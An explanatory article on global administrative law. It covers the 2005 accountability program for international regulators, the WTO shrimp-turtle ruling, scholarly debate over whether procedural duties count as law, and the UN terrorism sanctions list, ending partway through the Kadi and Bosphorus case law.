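# Global administrative law and the accountability of international bodies

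## What global administrative law is and why it was proposed

Global administrative law is a set of principles, procedures and review mechanisms for holding international regulators to account. It is also the name of a scholarly program that lawyers at New York University launched in the early 2000s to study those mechanisms and argue for more of them.

The program responds to a change in who makes regulatory decisions. A committee of the UN Security Council can put a person's name on a list, and governments then freeze that person's assets. In many countries, officials of the UN refugee agency decide who counts as a refugee. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers, agrees on how much capital banks must hold, and its members then apply the rules at home. Voters did not elect these officials to make such decisions, and no single parliament or court directly controls what they decide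 together.

National controls still exist, but they tend to apply too late. Stewart (2005), in *U.S. Administrative Law*, describes how decisions get past them. A parliament usually considers a treaty only once, at ratification. The treaty's committees and conferences then adopt further rules, which national agencies often implement under existing powers, without a new statute. A firm or a citizens' group may be able to comment on the agency's draft or challenge it in court, but by then officials have often settled the substance abroad. Working at two levels also favors people who have the resources to follow both, and Stewart reports that scholars worry the process filters out large but poorly organized groups, such as workers and the poor.

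### What administrative law does inside a state

Administrative law regulates government agencies. Stewart describes a structure, shared by the United States and many European countries, in which an elected legislature passes a statute and delegates the details to an agency. The agency makes rules and decides cases. An independent court can review those rules and decisions, and the public has access to government records.

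When an American federal agency wants to limit a pollutant, it ordinarily follows the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule with an explanation. A person with standing, meaning the right to bring a complaint or appeal before a reviewing body, can challenge the rule in court. The judges consider whether the agency followed the procedure, whether the evidence supports its findings of fact, whether it stayed within the law and whether it used its discretion arbitrarily. They do not set the pollution limit themselves, but they can make the agency show that it dealt seriously with the objections.

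Historically, this law mainly stopped officials from coercing people without legal authority. In recent decades, American courts have extended it to many more people, including those who would benefit from a regulation. Stewart attributes this to legislatures giving agencies such broad discretion that voters have little control over its use through elections alone. Procedure partly compensates by serving as a substitute form of representation.

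Administrative law differs between countries, but Kingsbury, Krisch and colleagues (2005), in *Global Governance as Administration*, find common elements across national systems: notice and consultation before a decision, reasons for it, and some way of having it reviewed. These are hard to apply to international bodies. A national agency is generally one step removed from an elected legislature, and its officials know that a court may review their decisions. International bodies are much further from any legislature, and in most cases no court can review what they decide.

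### The 2005 proposal

The program's founding text is *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, an article by Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005). They define the field as the "mechanisms, principles, practices, and supporting social understandings" that affect the accountability of global administrative bodies, especially those that secure transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and effective review. The definition is broad enough to include rules that hinder accountability, and they discuss one such rule, the immunity that protects international organizations from suit in national courts.

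The definition rests on the claim that much of what people call global governance is administration. Administration is defined mostly by exclusion, as global governance other than making treaties and settling disputes between parties. This leaves a great deal of routine work: standards that subsidiary bodies adopt, decisions about particular people or firms, and day-to-day supervision of how states carry out a regime.

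Many international lawyers rejected this view in 2005. They held that international bodies can coordinate or assist national administrations but lack the executive power that would make their own work administrative. Kingsbury and his co-authors replied by pointing to what these bodies actually do, and sorted the bodies into five types.

| Type of global administrative body | Example | Its work |
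|---|---|---|
| Formal international organization | World Health Organization | Assesses global health risks and issues warnings |
| Network of national officials | Basel Committee | Coordinates bank capital rules outside any treaty |
| National agency applying an international regime | A national climate regulator | Carries out international commitments on greenhouse gases |
| Hybrid public-private body | Codex Alimentarius Commission | Adopts food safety standards, with non-governmental groups taking part beside governments |
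| Private regulator | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Publishes technical standards for products and processes |

These are ideal types that overlap in practice. The authors call the work of national agencies in the third row distributed administration, because the agencies carry out an international regime and so act partly on its behalf. Such an agency answers to its own government, but its decisions also matter to foreign governments and publics that share the regime's goals.

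The hybrid and private bodies show that a body can have power without formal legal force. Codex standards are not binding by themselves, but a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement presumes that a national food safety measure is acceptable if it complies with them, and a country that departs from them may have to justify itself. ISO had adopted more than 13,000 standards by 2005. National law would typically treat a body like ISO as a private club, and the authors include it only "cautiously", because its standards have large economic effects and treaty bodies rely on them.

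Kingsbury and colleagues argue that these bodies, and the states, firms, individuals and campaign groups that deal with them, occupy a global administrative space. This field of activity overlaps with both diplomacy between states and regulation inside them, but neither international law nor national administrative law covers it adequately. They argue that some global bodies are too independent in practice to be seen as mere agents of states, which casts doubt on the familiar reassurance that these bodies answer to governments, which answer to voters. They also argue that global rules increasingly fix the content of national decisions in advance, so the formal need for national action no longer secures much independence. This casts doubt on a second reassurance, that national law can always catch a bad decision when a national agency applies it.

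They accept that how much weight to put on all this is a matter of judgment. They also concede that describing global power as administration could help entrench those who hold it, though it could equally give critics a clearer target. Looking back in *Frontiers of Global Administrative Law in the 2020s*, Kingsbury (2020) calls the original approach "explicitly a normative intervention". Its proponents described practices they had found and also wanted more of them.

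### Accountability and the four duties

Accountability is the central word in the definition, and it is hard to define. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define it strictly as someone's right to hold a power-holder to a set of standards, judge whether the power-holder has met them, and impose sanctions for failure. Accountability in this sense always operates after the fact, although fear of a sanction can change behavior beforehand. Impeachment therefore counts as a means of accountability, but a president's veto, which is a check on legislation, does not.

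It is harder to decide who should judge those in power. Grant and Keohane contrast a delegation model, in which power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power, with a participation model, in which they answer to the people their decisions affect. This difference explains a long-running dispute over the World Bank, which lends to developing countries. Its officials consider themselves accountable because they answer to superiors and ultimately to member states. Its critics see no accountability because the Bank does not answer to the people living with its projects. Each side can be right under its own model. Krisch (2006), in *The Pluralism of Global Administrative Law*, goes further, arguing that national, international and cosmopolitan constituencies compete over whom global regulators should answer to first, and that administrative-law tools do not settle which should win.

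Global administrative law offers a set of procedures that any of these constituencies might use. The core ones are the duties of transparency, participation, reasoned decisions and review, which Kingsbury calls a "quartet".

- **Transparency** means letting outsiders see what a body is doing and on what basis. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, for instance, opened more of their internal documents to the public after criticism of their secrecy.
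- **Participation** means hearing people before deciding. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, let governments comment before it put their jurisdictions on a list of non-cooperating ones.
- **Reasoned decisions** come with an explanation that deals with the main arguments. The world anti-doping regime requires a written, reasoned decision before measures against an athlete.
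- **Review** is examination of a decision by a person or body other than the one that made it, with power at least to recommend a change. The World Bank Inspection Panel, which looks into complaints that the Bank has broken its own policies, is a standard example.

Legality is the fifth element of the 2005 definition. It requires a body to stay within its powers and obey the rules that bind it, and much of what a reviewer tests is whether the body has done so. For example, according to Kingsbury and Donaldson (2011) in *Global Administrative Law*, the bylaws of ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names and addresses, allowed a person materially affected by a board decision to seek independent review on the ground that the decision broke ICANN's own articles or bylaws.

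The duties depend on one another. People cannot comment usefully on a draft they have never seen, and a reviewer has little to examine if a decision came without reasons. Each duty also has weaknesses. Kingsbury and Donaldson observe that a collective body may struggle to agree on coherent reasons, and that a reviewer can hardly be sure the stated reasons were the real ones. Review is also a much looser notion than appeal, since the reviewer may have no power to order a change. By Grant and Keohane's strict test, a body could publish its documents, invite comments and explain itself at length without being accountable to anyone, if nobody could impose consequences for what was revealed.

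The authors did not find these duties everywhere. In 2005 they reported that global bodies making general rules did not seem to have a settled practice of giving reasons, and that the UN refugee agency accepted only internal supervision. Some gaps may be defensible. Kingsbury notes that the procedures take time and money, can make negotiation less flexible and may defeat the purpose of a security regime if they disclose too much. A body that only aligns technical standards may need few of these procedures, at least where its choices leave few parties worse off. The case for them is much stronger where a regime shifts burdens from one group to another or can seriously harm individuals.

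All four duties concern how a body decides. Under them, the Basel Committee can be judged on whether it published its draft rules on bank capital, heard objections and answered them, but not on whether it chose the right level of capital. This restriction was deliberate. Administrative law in continental Europe usually covers all non-constitutional rules that bind administrators, and on that model the new field would have included substantive law such as human rights treaties. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart thought this would make the research agenda unmanageable and blur the value judgments in their own project. Kingsbury and Donaldson add the more political reason that it is extremely hard to find general agreement on substantive values, such as distributive justice, as a basis for most global bodies.

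The distinction between procedure and content is imperfect. The 2005 article lists proportionality, the idea that a measure should not go further than its purpose warrants, among the principles that might belong to the field, and cites a German court that criticized a sports federation for imposing a disproportionate doping penalty. A deeper problem is that good procedure can regulate a body whose authority nobody properly granted. Inside a state, a constitution and a statute normally settle the question of authority before administrative law applies. Kingsbury and Donaldson doubt that anyone can keep questions of authority and procedure separate for long at the global level.

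### Three aims, three kinds of procedure

"The Emergence of Global Administrative Law" (2005) distinguishes three purposes that such law might serve. The choice among them matters in practice, for example when a development bank finances a dam.

The least demanding aim is internal control, which means accepting the institution as it is and making its parts do their assigned jobs. For the dam, the bank's board would want an inspector who can find out whether staff followed the bank's environmental rules. Under this aim, a complaint from villagers downstream is valuable mainly because the board can learn from it something that managers may not have reported. Internal control suits a world in which states share few values, because it requires only compliance with rules they have already accepted.

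Protecting rights requires more. The villagers would need a hearing before the bank approves the loan, reasons that address their situation, and an independent reviewer they can approach themselves. On this view, an interference with someone's rights needs the same safeguards whether a national ministry or an international official is responsible. But this version rests on liberal values that not every state accepts. States and companies, not only vulnerable individuals, can also invoke rights against an overreaching regulator. For example, controversy followed when a foreign investor won a claim against Mexico over environmental regulations.

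Democracy, the most ambitious aim, would also give people outside the valley a say. The bank would publish its draft lending policies, take comments from anyone with a stake in them and explain how it had weighed those comments. Within a state, however, this kind of participation supplements an elected legislature, and there is no global legislature. Nor has anyone satisfactorily defined the global "public" that ought to be heard. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart say that global administration urgently needs a democratic theory but is "most unlikely to get one anytime soon". They suggest that it may be better for now to set democracy aside and pursue the two more modest aims, while leaving open whether that is feasible or even desirable.

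This is a considerable concession, since the absence of voters and parliaments is a large part of why global regulators are troubling. It also means that two supporters of global administrative law can want quite different institutions. The World Bank Inspection Panel, for example, partly serves each of the first two aims. The Bank created it partly to help its board control staff, and it also gives affected groups a forum, but it can only report and recommend. That might satisfy an advocate of internal control, but probably not someone who cares chiefly about the villagers' rights.

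The procedures can be built by national or international institutions. A "bottom-up" approach extends national law outward. Stewart suggests that American courts might require US regulators to invite public comment before entering international negotiations or, much more boldly, might refuse to recognize global rules made through an unfair process. A "top-down" approach creates hearings and reviewing bodies at the international level. The bottom-up approach can use courts that already work, but it risks conflicting national demands and gives powerful countries more leverage than weak ones. The top-down approach avoids some of these problems but needs the consent of powerful states, which tend to distrust strict legal procedures because they limit those states' freedom to act.

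### Older and parallel work

Much of this had precedents. From the mid-nineteenth century, governments set up international administrative unions for matters such as postal services, telecommunications, and weights and measures. Some of these unions could make secondary rules that took effect without national ratification, and legal scholars soon began to treat their work as a form of administration. In 1909 the American lawyer and political scientist Paul Reinsch identified an international administrative law distinct from the general law between states, and saw the unions as technical instruments of state sovereignty. By 1935 Paul Négulesco was describing an international administration that included national agencies working together, international organizations and even some private bodies, a list similar to the five types of 2005. After the Second World War this broad conception faded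 from most textbooks, and "international administrative law" came to mean mainly the internal law of international organizations, especially the rules and tribunals for staff complaints. These tribunals are an old example of independent review inside international organizations, but they mostly hear employment disputes and offer little to outsiders whom an organization has harmed.

While the New York group was returning to the subject, the administrative lawyer Sabino Cassese was developing a parallel account in Italy. Cassese (2005), in *Administrative Law Without the State?*, begins with the southern bluefin tuna, whose annual catch rose above 70,000 tons in the early 1960s and left far fewer mature fish. He presents the regulation of tuna fishing as the birth of global administrative law. Because national administrative law rests on a constitution, he then asks whether there can be a world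 administration without a world government. Another Italian scholar, Battini (2005), connects the new field with the growing direct effect of international regulation on private parties, which has led to the transplanting of national protections into international settings. Ten years later, Cassese (2015), in *Global Administrative Law*, reported that scholars still contested the definition of the field and had not settled its relationship to international and constitutional law.

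## The WTO shrimp ruling and the dispute over whether these duties are law

One of the field's leading cases is a 1998 ruling on shrimp imports by the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, which hears appeals in trade disputes between governments. The Appellate Body faulted American officials for how they decided which countries could sell shrimp in the United States. The officials held no formal hearings, gave no written reasons and allowed no appeal. The treaty clauses the Appellate Body relied on do not mention hearings or written reasons, so it had to derive those duties from much more general wording. Scholars of global administrative law have argued ever since about whether such duties are law and whom they bind.

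### The import ban and the certificates

Sea turtles drown in the nets that trawlers drag for shrimp. In 1987 the United States began requiring its own trawlers to reduce these deaths, mainly by fitting turtle excluder devices, which let a turtle escape from the net. In 1989 Congress extended the policy to foreign fleets. Section 609 of the new statute banned imports of shrimp caught with technology that could harm sea turtles, unless the State Department certified the country that caught the shrimp. The ban had to take effect by May 1991.

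A country could qualify if its fishing posed no threat to turtles, for example because none lived in its waters or its fishers used only artisanal methods. Otherwise it had to show that its program and the rate at which its vessels caught turtles were comparable to those of the United States. Under department guidelines, officials were supposed to consider other steps a country took to protect turtles. The United States acknowledged at the appeal hearing that, in practice, officials checked only whether a country required excluder devices or fell within one of a few narrow exceptions.

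At first the department applied the ban only to fourteen countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic, and gave them three years to adjust. Earth Island Institute, an American environmental group, sued. In December 1995 the US Court of International Trade held that the statute didn't allow this geographical limit and ordered the department to apply the ban worldwide by May 1, 1996, which gave every other exporting country four months to adjust. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand took the first step in a WTO complaint in October 1996.

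The lawsuit shows how unevenly national administrative law can work across borders. A domestic campaign group could challenge the guidelines in court, but the resulting order burdened foreign governments that had no formal opportunity to be heard when the department considered their certification.

### From treaty wording to procedural duties

A WTO panel, the first-instance tribunal, found that the ban broke Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which restricts import prohibitions. The United States relied on Article XX, a list of exceptions. The Appellate Body agreed in its report, *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998), that the ban fell within the exception for measures that conserve exhaustible natural resources. But the opening words of Article XX prohibit governments from applying such a measure in a way that amounts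 to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or to a disguised restriction on trade.

The United States argued that discrimination is justifiable if a conservation purpose explains it. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because it had already examined the purpose when it decided that the exception applied. If a good purpose were enough, the opening words would add nothing. The Appellate Body read them as a safeguard against abuse. It found support in the drafting history, because the original American proposal of 1946 had no such condition and Britain suggested one to stop governments from misusing the exceptions. It also connected the words with good faith, a general principle of law that requires states to exercise their rights reasonably. It therefore concluded that the opening words impose "both substantive and procedural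 requirements".

On substance, the Appellate Body objected that the United States was using an embargo to make other countries adopt essentially its own program, whatever the conditions in their waters. The State Department turned away even shrimp caught with approved devices if the country of origin had no certificate, which was hard to reconcile with the aim of saving turtles. The United States had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries and not with others. It had also given fourteen countries in the Americas more time to comply and more help with the technology. It justified the shorter deadline for other countries by saying that the devices had improved since 1991, but the Appellate Body replied that this ignored the cost of writing and enforcing new rules for very large fleets. India alone had about 47,000 mechanized nets, by its own estimate.

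The Appellate Body next found the certification procedure "arbitrary". State Department staff and fisheries officials made their inquiries without the applicant country's participation, and the country had no formal chance to answer arguments against it. The department gave no written reasons for granting or refusing a certificate. A country learned of a refusal only by noticing that its name was missing from a published list, and it could not appeal. The Appellate Body called the process "singularly informal and casual" and said that rejected applicants had been denied "basic fairness and due process".

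The Appellate Body supported this with Article X:3 of the GATT, which requires members to administer their trade rules in a "uniform, impartial and reasonable manner" and to maintain tribunals or procedures to review customs decisions promptly. It reasoned that if governments owe due process when they apply ordinary trade measures, they must be at least as careful with a measure that suspends other members' treaty rights. It concluded that the American procedures were contrary to "the spirit, if not the letter" of the article.

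Article X:3 expressly provides for review, at least in customs matters, so the objection to the missing appeal has some basis in the text. The Appellate Body had to infer the requirements for a hearing and written reasons from words such as "reasonable" and "arbitrary". *The Concept of 'Law' in Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, 2009) presents the case as one in which the tribunal deferred to American policy on turtles and objected to how officials reached their decision on India. That is right about the procedural part of the ruling, but the Appellate Body had already found unjustifiable discrimination on other grounds, so the ban as it stood would have failed even with faultless hearings.

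The ruling also protected only governments, so an Indian trawler owner, for example, gained no right to a hearing in Washington. Campaign groups gained slightly more, though at the WTO itself, where the Appellate Body reversed the panel's view that it could not accept unsolicited submissions from non-governmental organizations.

### What the United States changed

WTO members adopted the report in November 1998. Since they can reject such a report only by consensus, it was in effect binding. In July 1999 the State Department revised its guidelines. A country could now seek certification for a program that differed from the American one but was as effective. The department also promised to tell a government in writing if its bid for certification seemed likely to fail, explain why, and consider its response before making a final decision. Meanwhile, American officials opened talks on turtle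 conservation with countries around the Indian Ocean.

Malaysia still wanted the ban lifted and challenged it again. A compliance panel ruled for the United States in June 2001, and the Appellate Body upheld that ruling in October (Pruzin, 2001, *International Trade Daily*). The import ban survived, with a fairer and more flexible process for applying it. Supporters of global administrative law can count this as a success, since a powerful state had to listen to weaker ones and explain itself to them. But the outcome also gives some support to the Indian international lawyer B. S. Chimni's objection that procedural reform can make unequal power easier to accept.

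In this case an international body disciplined a national agency, which reverses the program's usual aim. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart still included it in 2005 as an example of distributed administration. MacDonald, in *The “Emergence” of Global Administrative Law?*, notes that many writers even regard international rules for national agencies as the field's paradigm case. Two of them, Gus Van Harten and Martin Loughlin, gave that status to investment arbitration, in which foreign companies bring claims against states.

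Such cases come first because the law and institutions they need are already in place. In the shrimp dispute, the United States had joined a treaty with a tribunal, which could apply existing text to an agency that already worked under law. Few of these conditions hold for the Basel Committee or a private standard-setter, and the shrimp ruling does not oblige either of them to give anyone a hearing.

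### Where else the duties might come from

International lawyers traditionally look for law in treaties, custom and general principles. In 2005, Kingsbury and colleagues considered each and doubted that the three sources together could account for the practices they had found.

Treaties seldom deal with administrative procedure, and those that do usually bind states rather than international organizations or networks of officials. The GATT, for example, binds the United States. Customary law has a similar limit, because lawyers still think it arises mainly from what states do. Even if every development bank began publishing its draft policies for comment, this would not readily count toward a customary rule.

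General principles look more promising, because most legal systems have some notion of a fair hearing. But international courts have used them sparingly, mainly for the internal affairs of international institutions or where national laws agree very widely. There is good reason to require wide agreement, since it prevents one group of states from imposing its legal traditions on the rest. A general duty to invite public comment on draft rules, as American agencies do, would probably fail that test. In the shrimp case, the Appellate Body used the general principle of good faith only to help interpret a treaty clause, so it did not have to rest a duty on that principle alone.

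Kingsbury and colleagues also considered holding international organizations accountable indirectly, through their member states. The European Court of Human Rights cannot apply its convention directly to most international organizations, so it requires governments that give powers to an organization to ensure that it protects rights to a roughly equivalent standard. Applied more widely, this approach would set a minimum level of protection. It would not settle how to adapt detailed national rules to an international committee, and it would help even less with private regulators.

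They tentatively proposed reviving *ius gentium*, the Roman idea of a law common to all peoples. It would cover norms that emerge from the practice of many kinds of actors, including international organizations and private bodies, and would not depend on agreements between states. They compared it to *lex mercatoria*, the commercial law that grew out of merchants' own practice. The comparison is imperfect because merchants were largely making rules for one another, whereas a global regulator's practice affects people who had no part in it.

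The authors asked whether a formal organization that adopts a hearing procedure should count for more than an informal network that refuses one, and how much consistent practice would create an obligation. They had no answer to either question. They also acknowledged that under *ius gentium* someone must decide whose practice represents everyone's, the same problem that makes courts cautious about general principles. They concluded that nobody could yet write down a definitive body of rules, even for formal intergovernmental organizations.

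MacDonald, who worked in the New York program, put the position more bluntly: "Global Administrative Law doesn't exist." He argues that to call something emerging is to admit that it does not exist yet. He accepts that there are many separate global administrative laws, such as participation rules in one organization and a complaints procedure in another. But no single law joins them, and a complainant would need one to hold a body to a duty it had never accepted.

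### Kingsbury's answer: law and "publicness"

Kingsbury's 2009 article takes up this problem. It starts from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that a legal system rests on social facts. In his account, the system has rules about conduct and further rules for identifying, changing and applying them. The most important of these further rules is the rule of recognition, the test officials share for deciding what counts as law. In a simple case, the test might be whether parliament passed the rule in question. Officials must also accept the test as a standard they ought to follow, rather than obey it merely out of fear.

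This approach suits a world without a global sovereign because it does not define law as a sovereign's commands. But Kingsbury concedes that global administrative law has no single rule of recognition. It has "no great charters, no celebrated courts" and no long history to draw on. At most, officials in particular fields may share their own test for what counts as law.

He therefore adds a requirement that he calls publicness. In a modern democracy, he argues, people expect law not only to come from an approved source but also to be the work of the whole society and to deal with matters of common concern. From this he derives principles for public bodies: they should keep within their legal powers, act rationally, use proportionate means, and respect the rule of law and some basic human rights. Review, reasons and openness give these principles practical content. A global body takes on these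 requirements when it claims to make law or wants others to treat its decisions as law-like.

The argument resembles the American philosopher Lon Fuller's view that law has an "inner morality", including clarity, publicity and a ban on abusing retroactive rules. Kingsbury admits that his argument is in some tension with Hart, who separated what law is from whether it is good. He tries to reconcile them by building publicness into the rule of recognition itself, so that officials would recognize as law only what meets the requirements of publicness.

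National lawyers usually ask whether a rule is valid. In global governance, often nobody has the authority to decide that, so it may be more useful to ask how much weight one body should give to another's decision. Kingsbury suggests that publicness counts for more when the formal source is weak, when resistance is strong, or when a decision affects private people and their basic rights.

His French examples show how this can work. Ms. Hamssaoui, a Moroccan, applied for a visa to visit her family in France. Officials refused because another country had entered a report on her in the Schengen Information System, a database that European governments share for border control. In 1999 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the refusal because officials had not told her why she had been reported or which country had reported her. On the same day it ruled for Ms. Forabosco,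 a Romanian whom Germany had listed in the database after refusing her asylum. The Schengen agreement did not allow a listing on that ground, so the court declined to rely on the German decision.

These rulings give more support to the idea that unexplained decisions deserve less weight than to the claim that global bodies have a legal duty to explain them. A French court can refuse to act on an unexplained foreign report, and the risk of refusal gives the network a reason to keep better records. But the court was reviewing a French visa decision under powers it already had. A legal duty is harder to establish for a global body that has never agreed to give reasons and whose decisions no court reviews. Kingsbury's theory explains why others might give that body's decisions less weight. It does not really establish that the body breaks the law by not giving reasons, and he acknowledges that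 practice has not yet made publicness a general condition of legal validity.

### The replies

The *European Journal of International Law*, which had published Kingsbury's article, printed replies by Alexander Somek and Ming-Sung Kuo in its November 2009 issue. In *The Concept of ‘Law’ in Global Administrative Law*, Kuo (2009) separates the problem of how to tell law from non-law once state consent no longer decides the matter from the problem of what makes the result legitimate. Kuo accepts that publicness offers a way to sort some practices from others, but thinks it does not make them legitimate because there is no public behind it.

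Kuo calls Kingsbury's approach "an end run around democracy". Kingsbury openly attaches publicness to the bodies that exercise power, since nobody has satisfactorily defined a global public. Kuo argues that this leaves publicness without a foundation, because a shared sense of obligation forms only within a community that has a common history and makes its own law. Global regulators are under only flimsy democratic control, and few outsiders know enough to contest what they do. Publicness is then reduced to a code of conduct among well-informed insiders, and its legitimacy becomes "post-public".

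This is a serious objection to any claim that open procedures make global rules democratic. It has less force where a decision is about a particular party, because the decision's effect on that person or state can justify requiring reasons and review. India should have been told why the State Department had refused it a certificate, and that conclusion doesn't require defining a global public. The same is true of Ms. Hamssaoui. Kuo's criticism applies much more strongly to participation in general rule-making, where someone has to decide whom to invite.

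Kuo later extended the attack to the idea of weight, arguing in *Inter-Public Legality or Post-Public Legitimacy?* that when officials weigh one another's norms, political calculation replaces legal reasoning. That is a real danger in a closed meeting of regulators, but it is a poor description of the Forabosco case, in which the court identified a specific legal error and explained it. The danger depends largely on whether the people doing the weighing have a text to apply and must give reasons.

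Others thought that Kuo had set the program too high a standard. Gartner (2011), in *Global Administrative Law & The Challenge of Legitimacy*, answered that nearly all scholars in the field want to make existing institutions more accountable, not to design a constitutional order. Ladeur (2011), in *“Constitutionalizing” Global Administrative Law or Experimenting with a Hybrid Transnational Legal Order*, suggested that the field may be a kind of "ersatz" for foundations that global governance lacks. The more modest aim Gartner describes avoids part of Kuo's criticism, but it does not explain why a body that dislikes the duties should regard them as binding.

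### International public authority

A group around the German lawyer Armin von Bogdandy approached the same institutions differently. In *Developing the Publicness of Public International Law*, von Bogdandy, Dann and Goldmann (2008) proposed studying the growing role of international institutions through public law. Their central concept is international public authority, broadly an institution's capacity to determine what others may do or to shape their situation, whether or not its act is formally binding. They argue that a public-law framework should justify and limit such authority wherever it exists.

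According to Kingsbury, von Bogdandy thought the New York program stretched too far and lacked a clear legal structure. He also doubted that anyone could separate administration from the other work of international institutions, since the institutions themselves rarely do. This last criticism is persuasive for a body like the UN Security Council, whose members may make high policy and decide about a named individual in the same week. The German approach avoids having to classify each act as administrative, but it does not provide a ready-made source for the duties either. Von Bogdandy expected general principles to serve "less as a source of law" than as condensed arguments drawn from comparing legal systems. A lawyer could use them to interpret an organization's rules or propose better ones, but would need another basis for saying that the organization must comply.

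### When the duty is written down

A treaty clause can supply that basis. In 1986 France and Djibouti signed an agreement on legal assistance which provided that "reasons shall be given for any refusal". When a French judge later declined to hand over the file on a murder investigation, Djibouti took France to the International Court of Justice. In 2008 the Court accepted that the judge had proper grounds for refusing, but held that France had broken the agreement by not giving Djibouti its reasons. The Court did not need to ask whether giving reasons was a custom, a general principle or an aspect of publicness, because the two governments had agreed to do it.

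The same would be true of an organization whose charter required it to hear affected parties, explain its decisions and submit to review. It could not deny having these duties, and the question of where they come from would largely be settled. Lawyers would still argue about what the duties mean, including what counts as a sufficient reason, who has standing to complain and how far a reviewer may go. The shrimp case shows how much can depend on a word like "reasonable".

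## The UN terrorism sanctions list: how listed people won a form of review

The UN Charter lets the Security Council order sanctions against threats to peace and obliges member states to carry them out, but it does not give individuals under sanctions a hearing or an appeal. In 2001 the Council's committee on Al-Qaida and the Taliban was freezing people's assets without any procedure for reconsidering cases. Today anyone on the Al-Qaida and Islamic State list can petition an independent Ombudsperson, whose recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless governments act to stop it. The change took about ten years and followed a series of rulings by courts that had no jurisdiction over the Council.

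### How the committee lists someone

Lawyers call the body the 1267 committee, after the 1999 resolution that created it. The resolution was meant to press the Taliban to hand over Osama bin Laden. All fifteen Security Council members sit on the committee. The Council soon extended the sanctions to Al-Qaida's associates anywhere in the world, and in 2015 it added the Islamic State.

Any government can propose a name by submitting a statement of its case. The committee's members then have a fixed period to object, and if none does, the name goes on the list. Nobody hears the person first, because someone who knew a freeze was coming could move the money. The Council describes the sanctions as preventive, so the proposing government does not have to prove a crime. Within three working days of a listing, the UN Secretariat must notify the country where the person is believed to be and the country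 of nationality, and it must publish a summary of the reasons, as the Charity & Security Network explains. Those governments are then responsible for telling the person.

A listing imposes an assets freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo, with no end date. A bank that releases money to a listed person without permission breaks the law, and so does an employer who pays wages. Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian whom the committee listed in 2006, could not board an aircraft or open a bank account, according to The National's *UN appoints arbiter for blameless caught on anti-terror watch list*. He was in Sudan at the time and lived in the Canadian embassy in Khartoum for more than a year. In 2009 a Canadian judge, Russel Zinn, ordered the government to bring Abdelrazik home and found nothing in the UN procedure that "recognises the principles of natural justice".

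### The Swedish cases and the procedure of 2002

The first serious dispute over the list involved Sweden. In November 2001, at the request of the United States, the committee listed three Swedish citizens of Somali origin because of their links to Al-Barakaat, a network that many Somalis abroad used to send money home. Sweden had to freeze their assets immediately. Its government had not seen evidence that would have justified this under Swedish law, and many Swedes sympathized with the three men. When Sweden asked the committee to remove them, other members objected. Two of the men came off the list in August 2002, after the United States agreed. The third, Ahmed Ali Yusuf, stayed on it until 2006.

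The committee adopted its first delisting procedure in 2002. A listed person had to persuade the government of their country of residence or nationality to take up the case. That government was expected to talk first to the government that had proposed the listing, and could then ask the committee to remove the name. Removal required the agreement of all fifteen members, so governments on the committee, which always include the United States, could block the removal of names they had proposed.

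This diplomacy on a person's behalf worked for two Swedes whose government was willing to argue with the United States, but it could not help someone whose own government had asked for the listing. In 2006 the Council added a "focal point", an office in the UN Secretariat to which listed people could send requests directly. The office passed the requests on to governments without taking a position on them.

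### The Kadi judgments

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, went on the list in October 2001. The UN is immune from suit in national courts, so Kadi challenged the regulation through which the European Community, the forerunner of today's European Union, had frozen his assets. Yusuf and the Swedish branch of Al-Barakaat brought a parallel case.

In September 2005 the Community's Court of First Instance rejected both claims. Under the UN Charter, members' obligations to the UN prevail over their other treaty obligations, and the court held that this bound the Community too. The regulation copied the committee's list and left the Community no discretion, so reviewing it would have meant reviewing the Security Council's decisions. The court thought it could review those only for breaches of *jus cogens*, the small set of rules, such as the ban on torture, that no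 state or organization may break. It found none. The freeze did not confiscate Kadi's property, and the rules allowed exceptions for basic living costs. The court admitted that Kadi had no judge to go to, but held that *jus cogens* did not require one in these circumstances.

The European Court of Justice, the higher court, reversed this in September 2008. It said it was reviewing only a Community regulation, and annulling it would not call into question the Security Council's authority in international law. It held that no treaty could exempt a Community measure from the basic rights protected by Community law. The judges accepted that the authorities could not warn Kadi before freezing his assets, but said the authorities had to tell him the grounds afterwards and give him a chance to respond. In nearly seven years they had done neither. Without the grounds, Kadi could not defend himself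 and the court could not check whether the freeze was justified.

The court rejected the argument by European governments and the Commission that the UN's delisting procedure was a reason for it not to intervene. It found that the procedure was still essentially diplomatic, that any committee member could block a removal, and that the committee did not have to give the applicant its reasons or evidence. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and Al-Barakaat, but left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the authorities could correct the procedural failings.

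The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his comments and froze his assets again in November 2008. Kadi went back to court, and in 2010 the lower court, by then called the General Court, annulled the new freeze. The Commission, the EU Council and Britain appealed.

The Court of Justice dismissed those appeals in July 2013, in the most important of the Kadi rulings on secret evidence. It held that EU authorities must be able to support at least one of the reasons for a listing with information or evidence. If security prevents them from showing that material to the listed person, the judges can examine it themselves and decide whether, for example, a summary would be enough. If the authorities give the judges nothing, the judges must rely only on what the person has seen. In Kadi's case the court found one allegation too vague.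 The others were specific enough for him to answer, and he denied them. The authorities had relied on the UN summary, apparently had little else, and offered no evidence to rebut his denials.

The judgment came too late to affect Kadi's UN listing, because the committee had already removed him in October 2012 after a review by the Ombudsperson.

### Al-Dulimi and equivalent protection

The European Court of Human Rights, which can review UN decisions only indirectly, through the European states that carry them out, faced a similar problem. It set out its "equivalent protection" test in the *Bosphorus* case of 2005, about an aircraft that Ireland had impounded under European rules. If an organization protects rights comparably to the European Convention on Human Rights, the court presumes that a state acts lawfully when it merely does what the organization requires. Claimants can rebut the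 presumption by showing that protection in their case was manifestly deficient. The test gives an organization a reason to set up its own review, because courts will then mostly leave its decisions alone.

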